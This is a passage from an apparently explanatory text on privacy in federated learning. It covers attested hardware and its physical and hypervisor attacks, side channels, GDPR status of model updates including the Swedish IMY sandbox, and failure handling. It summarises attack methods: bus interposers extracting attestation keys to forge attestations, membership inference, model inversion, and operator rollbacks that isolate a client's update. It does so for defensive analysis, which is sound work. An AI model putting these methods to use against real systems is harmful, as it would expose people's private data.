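*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on attested hardware, made public in October 2025, in which someone with physical access places a small device between a server's processor and its memory and observes the encrypted traffic. The researchers report building the equipment for under $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. On Intel's chips they extracted the keys that sign attestations, which let them produce valid-looking attestations for machines with no protection. On AMD's newest server chips they extracted a secret key from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

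A system like Google's relies on attestation at every link, so a forged attestation could lead a phone to encrypt its data for an unprotected machine, or a key service to give decryption keys to one.

The chipmakers consider such attacks outside what their products promise. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position unchanged. Customers buy this protection to keep their data from the cloud company, which has physical access to the hardware. Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

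Eichner and colleagues also excluded physical attacks, because they need great sophistication and have no known mitigation. The first reason has become weaker. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented another physical attack on Intel's and AMD's protected machines, using parts that cost $159. The paper lists data-centre staff, tampering during delivery, and legal orders as ways someone might gain access.

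Defenders of the approach reply that the attacker must also control the server's software. The Hacker News (2025) also reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy holds as long as either the hardware or the rest of the platform remains secure, so an attacker would need both to fail. This works well against an outside hacker, who would have to get into both the data centre and the software, but less well against a dishonest operator, who can cause both failures at once by opening the server.

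Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies that some services have started to adopt. Users can check that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors known to be in safe places. These checks would stop a stranger who attacks a server at home and uses its keys to impersonate a protected machine, but they cannot protect users from the company that runs the data centre. For Gboard, the hardware therefore makes cheating much harder for Google but not impossible. Google would have to tamper with a machine instead of quietly changing the server's code.

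Other attacks don't need a device between the processor and the memory. Mior and Skyfall, published in November 2026, require control of a server's hypervisor. Mior also requires control of the firmware that starts the machine, as well as a plug-in device such as a graphics card. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), both can expose data inside AMD's protected machines, and Mior can also fake attestations. AMD is issuing fixes for these attacks but not for the physical ones.

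Google's access policies can require a minimum version of the chip's security firmware, so the key service can reject machines that lack a fix. This doesn't protect data that leaked before the flaw was discovered. Each upload also keeps its original policy, so if Google set the minimum too low, the key service would still accept unpatched machines until the keys expire.

### Clues that encryption leaves visible

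A *side channel* is an indirect clue about the data a computation uses, such as how long the computation takes, which parts of memory it uses or how large its encrypted files are. If a program spends one second on each thousand messages, an operator who sees it take 50 seconds over one upload can tell that the upload's owner writes a lot, even though every message remains encrypted. Differential privacy limits what the released model reveals but has no effect on side channels.

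Neither Google's researchers nor AMD claims to have solved the side-channel problem. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) state that an earlier Google system with the same key service does not yet protect against side channels. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* classes one group of side channels as outside the scope of SEV-SNP, and the company advises developers to write programs whose running time and memory use do not depend on secret data. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding new side channels.

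Their system for Android statistics adds secure aggregation inside the protected hardware, so individual contributions stay hidden even if the hardware's protection fails. The training system can't copy this directly, because the worker machines need the text itself to compute gradients. If phones computed the gradients instead, secure aggregation would be possible, but the advantages of uploading data in advance would be lost.

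Google's operators can also see which uploads each round uses, though not what they contain. Hiding the selection would also allow the privacy accounting to include the protection that random sampling adds. Daly and colleagues suggest that the program could request more uploads than it needs and secretly use only some of them.

### Code that stays private

Companies may not want to publish everything, so the training program can load additional material while it runs, including private code that processes each phone's data. Google does not publish this material, which at first seems to defeat the purpose of the log.

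Eichner and colleagues reply that the DP guarantee holds whatever the private code does, provided that it processes one person's data at a time and the public code clips its output. If the private code multiplied Ana's contribution by 1,000, clipping would still reduce it to the maximum length. The public code must also clear the private code's memory between people, and auditors can check that it does. Otherwise the private code could store Ana's data and return it again in place of the next 99 people's, and noise set to hide one contribution would have to hide 100.

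The argument is sound, but it depends on the budget more than the usual DP guarantee does. With public code, an auditor can see that a program trains an ordinary keyboard model, which probably reveals much less than the worst case that $\varepsilon = 4.7$ allows. Private code could be written to reach the worst case, for instance by replacing each person's contribution with a signal for whether they typed a certain word. It could also deliberately use a side channel, for example by running slowly whenever it finds the word. Outsiders cannot measure how much the complete program reveals in practice, as Eichner and colleagues acknowledge.

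### Expiry dates without a clock

The key service deletes each decryption key after a set period, which makes all data encrypted for that key, including copies, unreadable. But protected machines have no reliable clock of their own, so the service uses the time the operator's computers report. Google calls the expiry "best-effort" because users cannot verify it.

The operator still has a reason to report the right time, because phones do not upload data when the clock is far off. If the clock runs far behind, new keys look expired. If it runs far ahead, the keys are not yet valid, and the service deletes older data early. The service never moves its clock backwards. An operator could stop the clock after collecting data, which would keep the old uploads readable but soon prevent new ones. Even then, only the programs in the attached policy could read the old uploads.

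### Ten million weights so far

Google moved training off phones partly to allow larger models, but the largest model it has trained in this system so far has 10 million weights. That is at the lower end of what Daly and colleagues thought phones could manage in 2024. The worker machines have not used graphics processors, and traffic between them and the root machine may also become a bottleneck.

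Protected hardware can run much larger models once they have been trained. Apple, Google and Meta use it to answer phone requests that are too demanding to process on the phone. Training is harder because the machines must also exchange updates for all the weights in every round. Some graphics processors offer similar protection, but Chuang and colleagues showed that an attacker could use a forged attestation to pass the checks on Nvidia's version while running the work unprotected.

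### Who does the checking

The log lets outsiders inspect the programs, but it does not ensure that anyone does. Eichner and colleagues note that phones could require an independent auditor's signature before accepting a program. As of March 2025, Google's system required only Google's own endorsement and an entry in the log.

Outsiders can now verify the server's side of the exchange more easily than the phone's, whereas in the older system the phone's side was easier to verify. Few phones have a TEE that could attest the software that collects the data and checks the log, and the app containing this software may be proprietary. Google publishes the source code for these steps, but users have no simple way to confirm that their phone runs it.

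## Whether model updates are personal data under the law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies only to *personal data*, meaning "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A patient's record is personal data, but an update that a hospital computes from a thousand such records is personal data only if somebody could realistically use it to learn something about one of those patients. The same test applies to the finished model.

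Some projects assume that model updates are not personal data. *Linking health data with trust* (2026), an article from CVDLINK, an EU-funded project on cardiovascular disease, claims that updates "carry no personal information". It then lists noise as a further protection that makes individual records very hard to reconstruct, but this protection would be unnecessary if updates never carried personal information.

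If a client's own records are about people, the GDPR applies to training on them, whether or not the resulting updates and model are personal data. That status determines what else the law covers.

| | If updates and model are anonymous | If they are personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Local training | GDPR applies | GDPR applies |
| Sending an update | No legal basis needed | The sender needs a legal basis and, for health data, an exception to the general ban on processing it |
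| Running the server | No GDPR duties for the updates | The operator has duties as a controller or processor |
| A request for erasure | Covers the records on the client | Can also cover stored updates and the model |
| A leaked update | Not a personal data breach | The controller may have to notify the authority, normally within 72 hours |

### Anonymous and pseudonymous data

If a hospital replaces its patients' names with numbers and keeps the list matching them, the records are *pseudonymous*. They remain personal data for the hospital, because it can look up the names. Data are *anonymous* if nobody can identify a person from them by realistic means, and the GDPR does not apply to them. For example, the statement that 37 of 210 patients returned to hospital within a month is normally anonymous.

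The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's national privacy authorities, warned in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it, and that a model's weights may have "absorbed" personal data during training. An update has no rows or names and looks more like a statistic than a patient list, but its appearance doesn't settle whether it is personal data.

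Data are personal if someone could identify a person from them by means that are reasonably likely to be used. Attackers can sometimes recover training records from model updates, and those records may point to identifiable people. On this reasoning, updates are personal data only where the attack is realistic and the recovered record leads to a person, so the argument does not cover every federation.

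### Whose means count

Under the GDPR, the relevant means of identifying a person are those available to the controller "or another person". The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this wording in *Breyer* (2016), which concerned a website operator that stored its visitors' internet addresses. Only the visitors' internet providers knew who used each address. The Court ruled that the addresses could still be personal data for the operator if it had legal means of obtaining that information. It added that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if the law forbids it or if it takes disproportionate time, cost and labour.

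In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court went further in distinguishing between holders of the same data. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to a consultancy. The Court ruled that pseudonymous data may not be personal for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. But the agency could identify the people who had commented, so it still had to tell them in advance who would receive their comments.

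Under this ruling, the same update could be personal data for the hospital that sends it but not for the server's operator. Secure aggregation strengthens the operator's case, because an operator that receives only masked updates and cannot unmask them has little means of identifying anyone. The case is much weaker if the operator can fill a cohort with fake clients. The ruling helps least when a company ships a model to a billion phones, since any of their owners could be the attacker.

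The EDPB issued its opinion nine months before this ruling. National authorities must take utmost account of the opinion, but must now read it together with the Court's more relative test.

### How unlikely is unlikely enough

The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant for every person in the training data. A model that reveals nothing about 9,999 patients but reproduces the record of the only patient with a rare disease is therefore not anonymous.

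The EDPB expects authorities to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model that only a hospital's staff can use may need less testing than one that anybody can download. Passing tests against known attacks is evidence only that a model resists those attacks. The finding that reconstruction by gradient matching is improbable for modern image networks would therefore help a hospital that trains such a network on scans, but not one that trains a model on tables of patient data. If a controller's documents do not show that it took effective measures to make the model anonymous, an authority may find that the controller has breached its duty of accountability, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

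Differential privacy fits this standard better than attack tests do, because its limit applies to every person and to future attacks. The EDPB lists it among the techniques that authorities should look for, but does not specify a sufficient value of $\varepsilon$.

A calculation shows why that matters. In the earlier training run with $\rho = 0.5$, an attacker who wrongly accuses 1% of non-participants can catch at most 9% of participants. Suppose the attacker starts out believing that there is a 1% chance that Ana took part. If the attack then points to Ana, the chance rises to at most

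$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.09}{0.01 \times 0.09 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 8\% .$$

The attacker is now eight times as confident that Ana took part, though she probably did not. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that risk is insignificant, particularly if taking part would reveal a diagnosis.

### From a record to a person

A recovered record may not identify anyone. Suppose an attacker learns that the training data included a 91-year-old man with blood group AB. If 400 men of that age live in the region and 5% have that blood group, 20 men fit. If the record also shows that he spent 11 days in hospital with heart failure and returned within a month, perhaps only one man fits, and a neighbour could recognise him. The EDPB refers to three older criteria for this step: whether someone can single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer information about a person.

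Text often makes it trivial to identify a person, because messages and hospital notes contain names. A phone's update usually reflects one person, whereas a hospital's combines data from many patients. If the server can link the phone's update to a device or an account, even a crude inference, such as that the owner types in Japanese, is information about an identifiable person, whether or not anyone reconstructs a message.

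### Two Swedish healthcare providers

Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. With support from AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, they designed a two-member federation with a central server to train a model on data such as patients' sex, age and length of stay. The project used no real patient data.

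In autumn 2022 the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) advised two healthcare providers in its first *regulatory sandbox*, a scheme in which an authority helps a project interpret the law. IMY published its conclusions on three questions in *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023).

1. May each provider train on its own patients' records? It appeared so. Swedish law allows providers to use records to improve the quality of care, and IMY interpreted this to include AI tools, although lawmakers in the 1990s had mainly had incidents and complications in mind.
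2. Does combining the weights disclose one provider's patient data to the other? IMY concluded that it could, because the local weights might "remember" personal data.
3. Is there a legal basis for that disclosure? Patient data are generally secret in Sweden. IMY did not assess whether an exception to secrecy applied.

For the second question, IMY considered two attacks that require only the combined model and the attacker's own training data. In the first, membership inference, one provider feeds real and invented patient records into the combined model and trains another model on the results to recognise patients from the training data. In the second, model inversion, the provider starts with a random patient record, adjusts the values until the predicted chance of readmission is close to 100%, and treats the result as a probable training record. In both cases, the provider then removes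 its own patients, and those who remain probably belong to the other provider.

The providers estimated that an attack would take a specialist a couple of weeks of deliberate work and might fail. IMY called such an attack "possible, albeit cumbersome".

The model inversion attack is weak evidence of disclosure. A model that has learned that long stays predict readmission will give a high score to any patient with a long stay, whether or not that patient was in the training data. IMY also concluded only that disclosure could not be ruled out, a stricter standard than the GDPR's, under which the means of identification must be reasonably likely to be used. A provider that carried out the attack would be deliberately prying into another provider's patients.

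IMY also has good arguments. Two weeks of a specialist's time is hardly a disproportionate effort, and an employee might act without permission. The usual remedies, secure aggregation and noise, work badly in a federation with only two participants. IMY suggested limiting the model's complexity and amount of training, and adding differential privacy, but did not examine these measures.

According to Valadi and colleagues, IMY's conclusion led the providers not to extend the project. One of these researchers works at AI Sweden, which had supported the project. The researchers describe the danger as gradient inversion, but the two attacks that IMY analysed use the combined model instead of a single client's update. Better evidence that gradient inversion fails would therefore not have removed IMY's concern.

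Valadi and colleagues also report that the Swedish position has since shifted, and that regulators increasingly see privacy technology, including federated learning, as a way to share data responsibly if the project assesses its specific risks. This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal, because IMY had stressed in 2023 that its conclusion did not apply to every form of federated learning.

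### The European supervisor's paper and the pending reform

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and Spain's privacy authority took a similar position in June 2025 in the bulletin *TechDispatch Federated Learning* (2025). They wrote that reconstructing training data from updates is complicated, succeeds for only a fraction of the data, and may be impossible in most cases, but that controllers should still assess the risk when they design the system. In ordinary machine learning, controllers need to assess only the final model, but in federated learning they should also assess the local models that clients exchange. The bulletin is not an official policy position of the EDPS.

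The legal definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus*. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a package to cut businesses' compliance costs. It would have amended the GDPR so that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. A server operator could then have relied on the text of the law as well as on *EDPS v SRB*.

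The member states agreed on a different position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) criticises them for opening personal data to AI training at the expense of privacy.

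The Council must still negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the changes to the GDPR as planned on 17 November 2026. For now, federations must follow the existing definition and the Court's interpretation of it.

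### A different approach in the United States

The guidelines from NIST, the US standards body, by Near, Darais and colleagues, mentioned in the section on differential privacy, do not define personal data. They explain how to judge a claim of differential privacy by checking how large $\varepsilon$ is, whether the guarantee protects a record or a person, and whom people must trust with the raw data. An evaluator who applied them to the Swedish design would find no guarantee, because the design included no noise. This is a clearer answer than IMY could give, but it has no legal consequences, since the guidelines are voluntary and do not cover which risks the law permits.

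Under HIPAA, the US law on health records, hospitals may treat data as de-identified if an expert finds only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient. Like the test in *EDPS v SRB*, this one depends on who receives the data, and like the EDPB's, it sets no numerical threshold.

NIST has also worked with the British government on federated learning, according to DataGuidance's *RTA and NIST publish blog post on federated learning and data protection*. The result, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), includes advice from the UK's privacy regulator. It recommends that organisations assess whether an attacker could observe gradients, follow the model's changes over time, see a single client's update or manipulate the model. It also recommends combining federated learning with a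 protection for the finished model, such as differential privacy.

### Who is responsible, and on what basis

A *controller* decides why and how to process personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on a controller's behalf. A company that chooses the purpose, writes the training program and selects the phones is probably the controller of the training on each phone, even if the data stays on the phones. Hospitals that choose a model and its variables together may be joint controllers. IMY treated each Swedish provider as the controller of its local training but left open who would be responsible for the central server. The EDPB advises settling these roles before processing begins.

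Every controller needs a legal basis. Explicit patient consent is only one possibility for health data, although CVDLINK's article presents it as a requirement. In the Swedish case, IMY considered a task in the public interest to be the right basis, together with the GDPR's exception for healthcare.

Companies often rely on *legitimate interest*. According to the EDPB, they must then show that the interest is lawful, clearly described and real, that they need the data to pursue it, and that people's own interests do not outweigh it. Federated learning can help a company show that it needs the data, because the company must consider whether a less intrusive method would do. A company that wants to collect raw data centrally may also have to explain why it could not train locally. People also have the right to object.

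One member without a legal basis can cause problems for the whole federation, because everyone receives the resulting model. If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects any other organisation that deploys it to check that it was not trained unlawfully, and to check more thoroughly for riskier uses. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training does not affect the other members' later use of it.

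### Removing a person from a model

People can ask a controller to erase their data, such as when the controller processed the data unlawfully, and an authority can order erasure without a request. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, a commentary on the EDPB's opinion, notes that erasure may be technically complex for AI models. For example, if a hospital deletes a patient's record, the weights already trained on it stay the same.

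Subtracting a departed client's updates from the shared model can leave some of its influence behind, because those updates also affected what other clients sent. Take clients A and B from the earlier example, whose data fit weights of 0 and 1. They start from a weight of 0 and take one step of 0.1 per round. After ten rounds the shared weight is 0.75, because B's updates added 1.00 and A's subtracted 0.25. If B leaves and the server subtracts B's updates, the weight becomes −0.25. If B had never taken part, the weight would have stayed at 0, where A's loss is lowest. A's updates were nonzero only because B's had moved the weight away from 0.

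The exact remedy is to retrain the model without the person's data, starting from a version that predates their first contribution. Twenty hospitals could do this, at some expense. A keyboard company would have to recruit millions of phones again, many of which no longer hold the same messages. Even the faulty subtraction requires the server to keep every client's updates. This conflicts with the aim of deleting them quickly, and secure aggregation prevents the server from having individual updates at all.

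If a differential privacy guarantee is strong enough to make the model anonymous, Ana's right to erasure does not extend to the model. Otherwise, the controller still has to deal with her request. The EDPB lets authorities choose a proportionate measure, up to deleting the whole model.

### Security beyond secrecy

The GDPR also requires controllers to protect personal data with measures that match the risk. For federated learning, the EDPS suggests encrypting data stored on the clients, using secure aggregation or trusted execution environments, and adding differential privacy, alongside conventional security measures. It notes that a federation has no central store of raw data, so a single breach is very unlikely to expose everyone's records. However, an attacker can target the least protected client, and phone owners seldom have security staff as a hospital does.

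If processing is likely to put people at high risk, which is often true of large-scale use of health records, the controller must also carry out a *data protection impact assessment* before the processing starts. This is a written analysis of the risks and the measures against them. In a federation, it must cover the exchanged updates and the server as well as the local records.

The GDPR's security article covers the confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience of the systems that process personal data, and the ability to restore access to the data promptly after a technical failure. A hospital could therefore breach the GDPR without leaking any data, for instance if a crash during training cut its doctors off from patient records for days.

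## When participants or servers fail

Most failures in a federation have ordinary causes, such as a flat battery, a cut cable or a mistake in a settings file. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) separates failures in time, where a result comes late or never, from failures in value, where a result arrives but is wrong. A server can detect missing messages by counting those that arrive, but a wrong update has the same format as a right one. The table lists the common failures and the dependability attribute that each puts at risk.

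| Failure | Does anyone notice? | Attribute at risk |
|---|---|---|
| A client crashes | Yes, after missed check-ins or a timeout | Reliability, if no other client holds similar data |
| A client loses its connection | Yes, but the server cannot tell this from a crash, and the client may go on training | Availability, for that client |
| A client misses the deadline | Yes | Reliability, if the same clients are late every time |
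| A client trains with wrong settings or badly prepared data | Often not | Integrity, and maintainability, because engineers cannot look at the data |
| A gateway fails | Yes if it falls silent, often not if it passes on old or partial averages | Availability for a whole site, or integrity |
| The central server fails | Yes, at once | Availability, and reliability if it loses finished rounds |

Suppose one hospital records tumour volume in cubic millimetres while the others use cubic centimetres. A tumour of 24 cubic centimetres then appears in that hospital's training data as 24,000. The training program reports no error, and the server averages the resulting update with the rest. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, such bugs can change training drastically, and finding them without looking at the raw data remains an open problem.

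In the system that Bonawitz and colleagues at Google described in 2019, each phone logs the training steps it completes, without personal information. If many phones finish training and then fail to upload, the network is probably at fault; if they fail just after loading the model, the model probably is. Engineers found from the logs that some phones were training when they should not have been, and that far more phones were dropping out than expected. Because the logs record the process and not the data, engineers could not use them to find a data error such as a wrong unit of measurement.

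Poor connections can also stop training. Mwanje, Obadofin and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving the Edge*, ran the Flower software on simulated low-end Raspberry Pis and made the network steadily worse. Delays of up to 5 seconds only slowed training. With longer delays, the operating system timed out before the client and server had opened a connection, and no training took place. Losing up to 30% of data packets did no harm, because the network software resends them. Between 30% and 50%, training time rose by 220%, and above 50% training failed. According to the paper, rural Africa typically has delays of 0.5 to 3 seconds and packet loss of 10% to 30%, so Flower should work there, though slowly.

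### One phone among thousands, one hospital among four

In a Gboard round with 6,500 phones, each phone accounts for about 0.015% of the average. If one drops out, another takes its place, and someone else has probably typed similar things. In a federation of four equally large hospitals, each accounts for 25% of the average. If one drops out, no substitute is available, and it may be the only hospital that treats a certain disease.

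A gateway failure is serious even if it disconnects few devices. If one of 50 gateways fails, the server loses only 2% of the devices, but they are all at the same site and may be the only ones monitoring a particular machine.

When a client is absent for long, the model can drift toward the clients that remain. Suppose that clients A and B from the section on differing data take one step of 0.1 per round and have reached the joint optimum of 0.8 when B's computer crashes. A now trains alone, and each round multiplies the weight by 0.9. After ten rounds the weight is 0.28, A's loss has fallen from 0.32 to 0.04, and B's loss has risen from 0.08 to 1.04. The true average loss has risen from 0.20 to 0.54, but the reported average has dropped to 0.04 because only A is left to evaluate the model.

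If B then returns for two rounds, the weight rises back to 0.51 and B's loss falls to 0.49. Two rounds at the end of training therefore help B more than two at the beginning, because later rounds without B would undo the early gains.

### Six datasets with one participant missing

In *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality*, Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2026) looked for these effects in real data. Federations of 4, 6 or 8 participants trained for 30 rounds on six datasets: two of small photographs, two of tables and two of time series from solar power stations. One participant took part in training and evaluation in only two rounds, at the start, in the middle or at the end. In a fourth variant, it took part in the first two rounds and the last two.

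The researchers also varied how much the participants' data differed. They drew two of the divisions from Dirichlet distributions and made the third by hand, giving participants some shared classes of record and some that nobody else had. For classification they used the macro F1 score, in which losing a rare class lowers the score as much as losing a common one.

Leaving the missing participant out of the evaluation made scores too high for all three kinds of data. The overestimate grew as participants' mixtures of classes became more different, while differences in their number of records mattered less. It was small for a table with only two classes, since the remaining participants had examples of both. On one of the solar datasets, it seemed to grow as training went on.

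When a site crashes and drops out of evaluation, the model's score can rise even though the model has not improved, which can hide the effects of the crash. Many federations stop training or release a model once its score passes a threshold, so a crash can trigger either step too early. In a hospital, this would also put patient safety at risk. One precaution is to compare scores only between rounds in which the same sites evaluated the model.

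The timing of the absence mattered too. On the photographs, quality jumped whenever the participant was present. Taking part at the end restored some of the lost quality, and taking part at both the start and the end restored more, but neither matched a run without failures. The pattern broke down in two situations:

- When a participant held classes that nobody else had, it hardly mattered which two rounds it joined. The model could not learn those classes properly in so short a time.
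- In the two-class table with highly skewed data, the participant's return in later rounds made the model worse. It held the most records, mostly of one class, and probably pulled the model too far towards them.

Stricker and colleagues then found that the finished model performed worse for the participant that had failed than it did in a run without failures. Adding participants with similar data reduced this gap, but adding participants with new classes of their own increased it.

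They also tried to predict which participant's absence would do the most harm, using Shapley values, a game-theory measure of how much each member contributes to a group's result. The values identified a participant with very unusual data but did not reliably rank the others. In one test, the model was best when the lowest-ranked participant was missing. A federation that acted on such a ranking might neglect the site with the rarest patients. The method also needs test data on the server, which hospitals may be unable to provide.

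The failed participant in this study misses 26 or 28 of the 30 rounds, so the results provide little evidence about a hospital that goes offline for an afternoon. Only one participant fails at a time, and the researchers expect several simultaneous failures to do more damage. Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2025), in *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, had already found over-optimistic evaluation in a 20-round study that used only images.

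### Killing clients on purpose

In other experiments, client failures appeared almost harmless. Banerjee and colleagues killed simulated clients of their Flotilla system one after another without restarting them. In *Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Distributed Asynchronous Federated Learning with Adaptive Termination Detection*, Akkinepally, Piduguralla and colleagues (2025) crashed clients that train without a server. In *AuditFL*, Balla and Lalis (2026) removed updates from a federation that records each round in a blockchain-style ledger.

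| Test | Clients | Data | Failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | 208 | Photographs, dealt out evenly | 89 clients in 2,000 seconds | 57.1% accuracy, against 57.4% without failures |
| Akkinepally and colleagues | 4 to 12 | Photographs, skewed | A third of the clients | Accuracy close to that of a smaller federation without failures |
| Akkinepally and colleagues | 4 to 12 | Photographs, skewed | All but one client | Much lower accuracy, but above the 26% of clients that always trained alone |
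| Balla and Lalis | 50 | Handwritten digits, skewed | Up to half of the updates | Accuracy within a few tenths of a percentage point |

These results agree with those of Stricker and colleagues, because the surviving clients usually had data like those of the clients that failed. Banerjee and colleagues distributed the photographs evenly, so any half of the clients could represent them all. Balla and Lalis skewed the data, but 25 clients still usually cover all ten digits, and the task is easy.

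All three tests are also small. Balla and Lalis trained for 12 rounds with three random starting points and ran the failure tests in a simple simulation of the ledger. Akkinepally and colleagues ran all their clients on three powerful machines in one local network and assumed no messages would be lost. None of the three groups included clients that crash and come back with damaged data.

Mwanje and colleagues found that Flower could train with 90% of its clients gone if its operators had lowered the minimum share of clients per round to 10%. Training then took 23% longer. But a low minimum lets a few clients decide what the model learns and weakens secure aggregation, which needs a large cohort.

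### When the server crashes

Large systems limit the damage from a server crash by dividing the work among many programs. In Google's 2019 system, *selectors* accept phones, *aggregators* add up their updates, a *master aggregator* runs each round, and a *coordinator* oversees the whole process. If an aggregator crashes, the round loses only the phones connected to it. If the master aggregator crashes, the round fails and the coordinator restarts it from the last finished model. If the coordinator crashes, the selectors start a new one, and a shared lock ensures there is never more than one. In Meta's Papaya, according to Huba and colleagues, phones already training continue while a new coordinator takes over, but no new phones can join for about 30 seconds.

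Smaller federations often run a single server program. Banerjee and colleagues killed Flotilla's server after every five rounds while 46 Raspberry Pis were training. A replacement, on the same computer or a second one, was ready about 0.8 seconds after it started and continued from a session record in a separate database. Accuracy followed much the same path as without crashes. Repeating the interrupted round took another 171 seconds, about as long as a normal round, so a crash every five rounds adds roughly a fifth to the training time. The database kept running throughout the test. If it fails along with the server, the replacement has to go back to the last copy on disk, which may be several rounds old.

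Saved copies can undermine privacy. For a medium-sized image network, one of Flotilla's copies took up 560 megabytes, and the latest models from the 12 clients accounted for 517 of those. Anyone who obtained the file could subtract the shared model from each client's model and get every client's update. Google's 2019 system avoided this by keeping updates in memory and writing nothing to disk until it had added them up, but this meant a crash could destroy a whole round.

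### Why a restart can cost privacy

Differential privacy complicates recovery further. Suppose that a server adds up a round's clipped updates, adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 and publishes the result, then crashes before recording the release. After restarting, it repeats the round with fresh noise. Outsiders can then average the two results to remove some of the noise. An operator could do the same by rerunning rounds. The round's privacy loss $\rho$ doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, but the privacy accountant has counted only one release.

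Repeating a round does no harm if nobody saw the result of the first attempt. Daly and colleagues built this principle into Google's system for training in protected hardware. In their example, a program is set to train for 1,000 rounds, releasing a model every 10 rounds and saving encrypted recovery information after every round. It fails in round 206, after last releasing a model in round 200.

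| Restart from the end of | Rounds repeated | Second release of an old result? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 205 | 206 | No | Yes |
| Round 200 | 201 to 206 | No | Yes |
| Round 199 | 200 to 206 | Yes, the model from round 200 | No |

The program may therefore restart from any point between the ends of rounds 200 and 205, though restarting from the end of round 205 wastes the least work. The key service enforces this rule through its record of each release, which also identifies the matching recovery information. A new machine receives this record and rejects anything older.

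Under the rule, a program that releases results more often has fewer restart points. One that released a model after every round could resume from only one. If the storage system lost all the permitted recovery files, the run would end with the model from round 200, because the system accepts a program only on its first run or from a permitted point. A restart that reproduced the same noise and the same choice of clients would give the same answer without any further loss of privacy, but the rule makes no exception for this.

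An operator may also cause a crash deliberately. Protected hardware hides its memory from the operator but does not stop them from cutting the power, withholding messages or restoring an older saved state (a *rollback*). *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who runs the same aggregation twice, once without a particular client's update, and compares the results to learn that update.

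### Replacing the single server

Wu and colleagues address this with a group of protected servers that keep a common record of the training, so that one operator cannot secretly return it to an earlier state. In tests with nine servers, accuracy was almost unaffected when four crashed. When the leading server crashed, training paused for about a second while another took over. When eight crashed at once, training stopped. Reaching 84% accuracy took 2,350 seconds, compared with 1,210 seconds for a single protected server, mostly because the servers have to agree on each step.

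Groups of this kind usually keep working as long as a majority of their members do. Meta's system for collecting statistics, described in *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), saves its progress in encrypted form and loses it only if most of the machines holding the key fail. If each of five machines has a 1% chance of being down on a given day, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are down is about one in 100,000. A power cut or a faulty software update can stop all five together, so the machines should be in different buildings and receive updates at different times.

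Several servers can also divide the clients among themselves. In *Distributed Federated Learning by Alternating Periods of Training*, Bhattacharyya and Kalaimani (2026) have each server alternate between training with its own clients and exchanging models with the other servers. They prove that, with suitable settings, all the servers reach nearly the same model, close to the ideal one. But each client belongs to a single server, so if a server fails, training loses its clients' data until someone reassigns those clients.

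Another option is to divide the model. In *ERIS* (2026), each client splits its update into pieces and sends them to different aggregators. If one aggregator is unreachable, its part of the model misses that round's update and can catch up later. Accuracy stayed close to normal until about half of the connections failed. Beyond that, training was too slow to finish within the 200-round limit.

Peer-to-peer learning removes the server but creates much more traffic. According to *Beyond Parameter Space* (2026), total traffic grows in proportion to the number of clients when they use a server, but in proportion to the square of that number when every client sends its model to every other. With a 40-megabyte model, 20 hospitals exchange 1.6 gigabytes per round through a server and 15.2 gigabytes without one. For 100 hospitals, the figures are 8 and 396 gigabytes.

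*MAR-FL* (2025) reduces this traffic by having peers average in small groups and then regroup. For example, sixteen hospitals can form a four-by-four grid. Each hospital averages its model with the three others in its row, then averages the result with the three others in its column, which gives all sixteen the overall average. Each hospital sends six models instead of fifteen, and a crash in one group does not stop the others. However, unless the hospitals mask their models, each one sees its partners' models, which only the server would see in a federation that had one.

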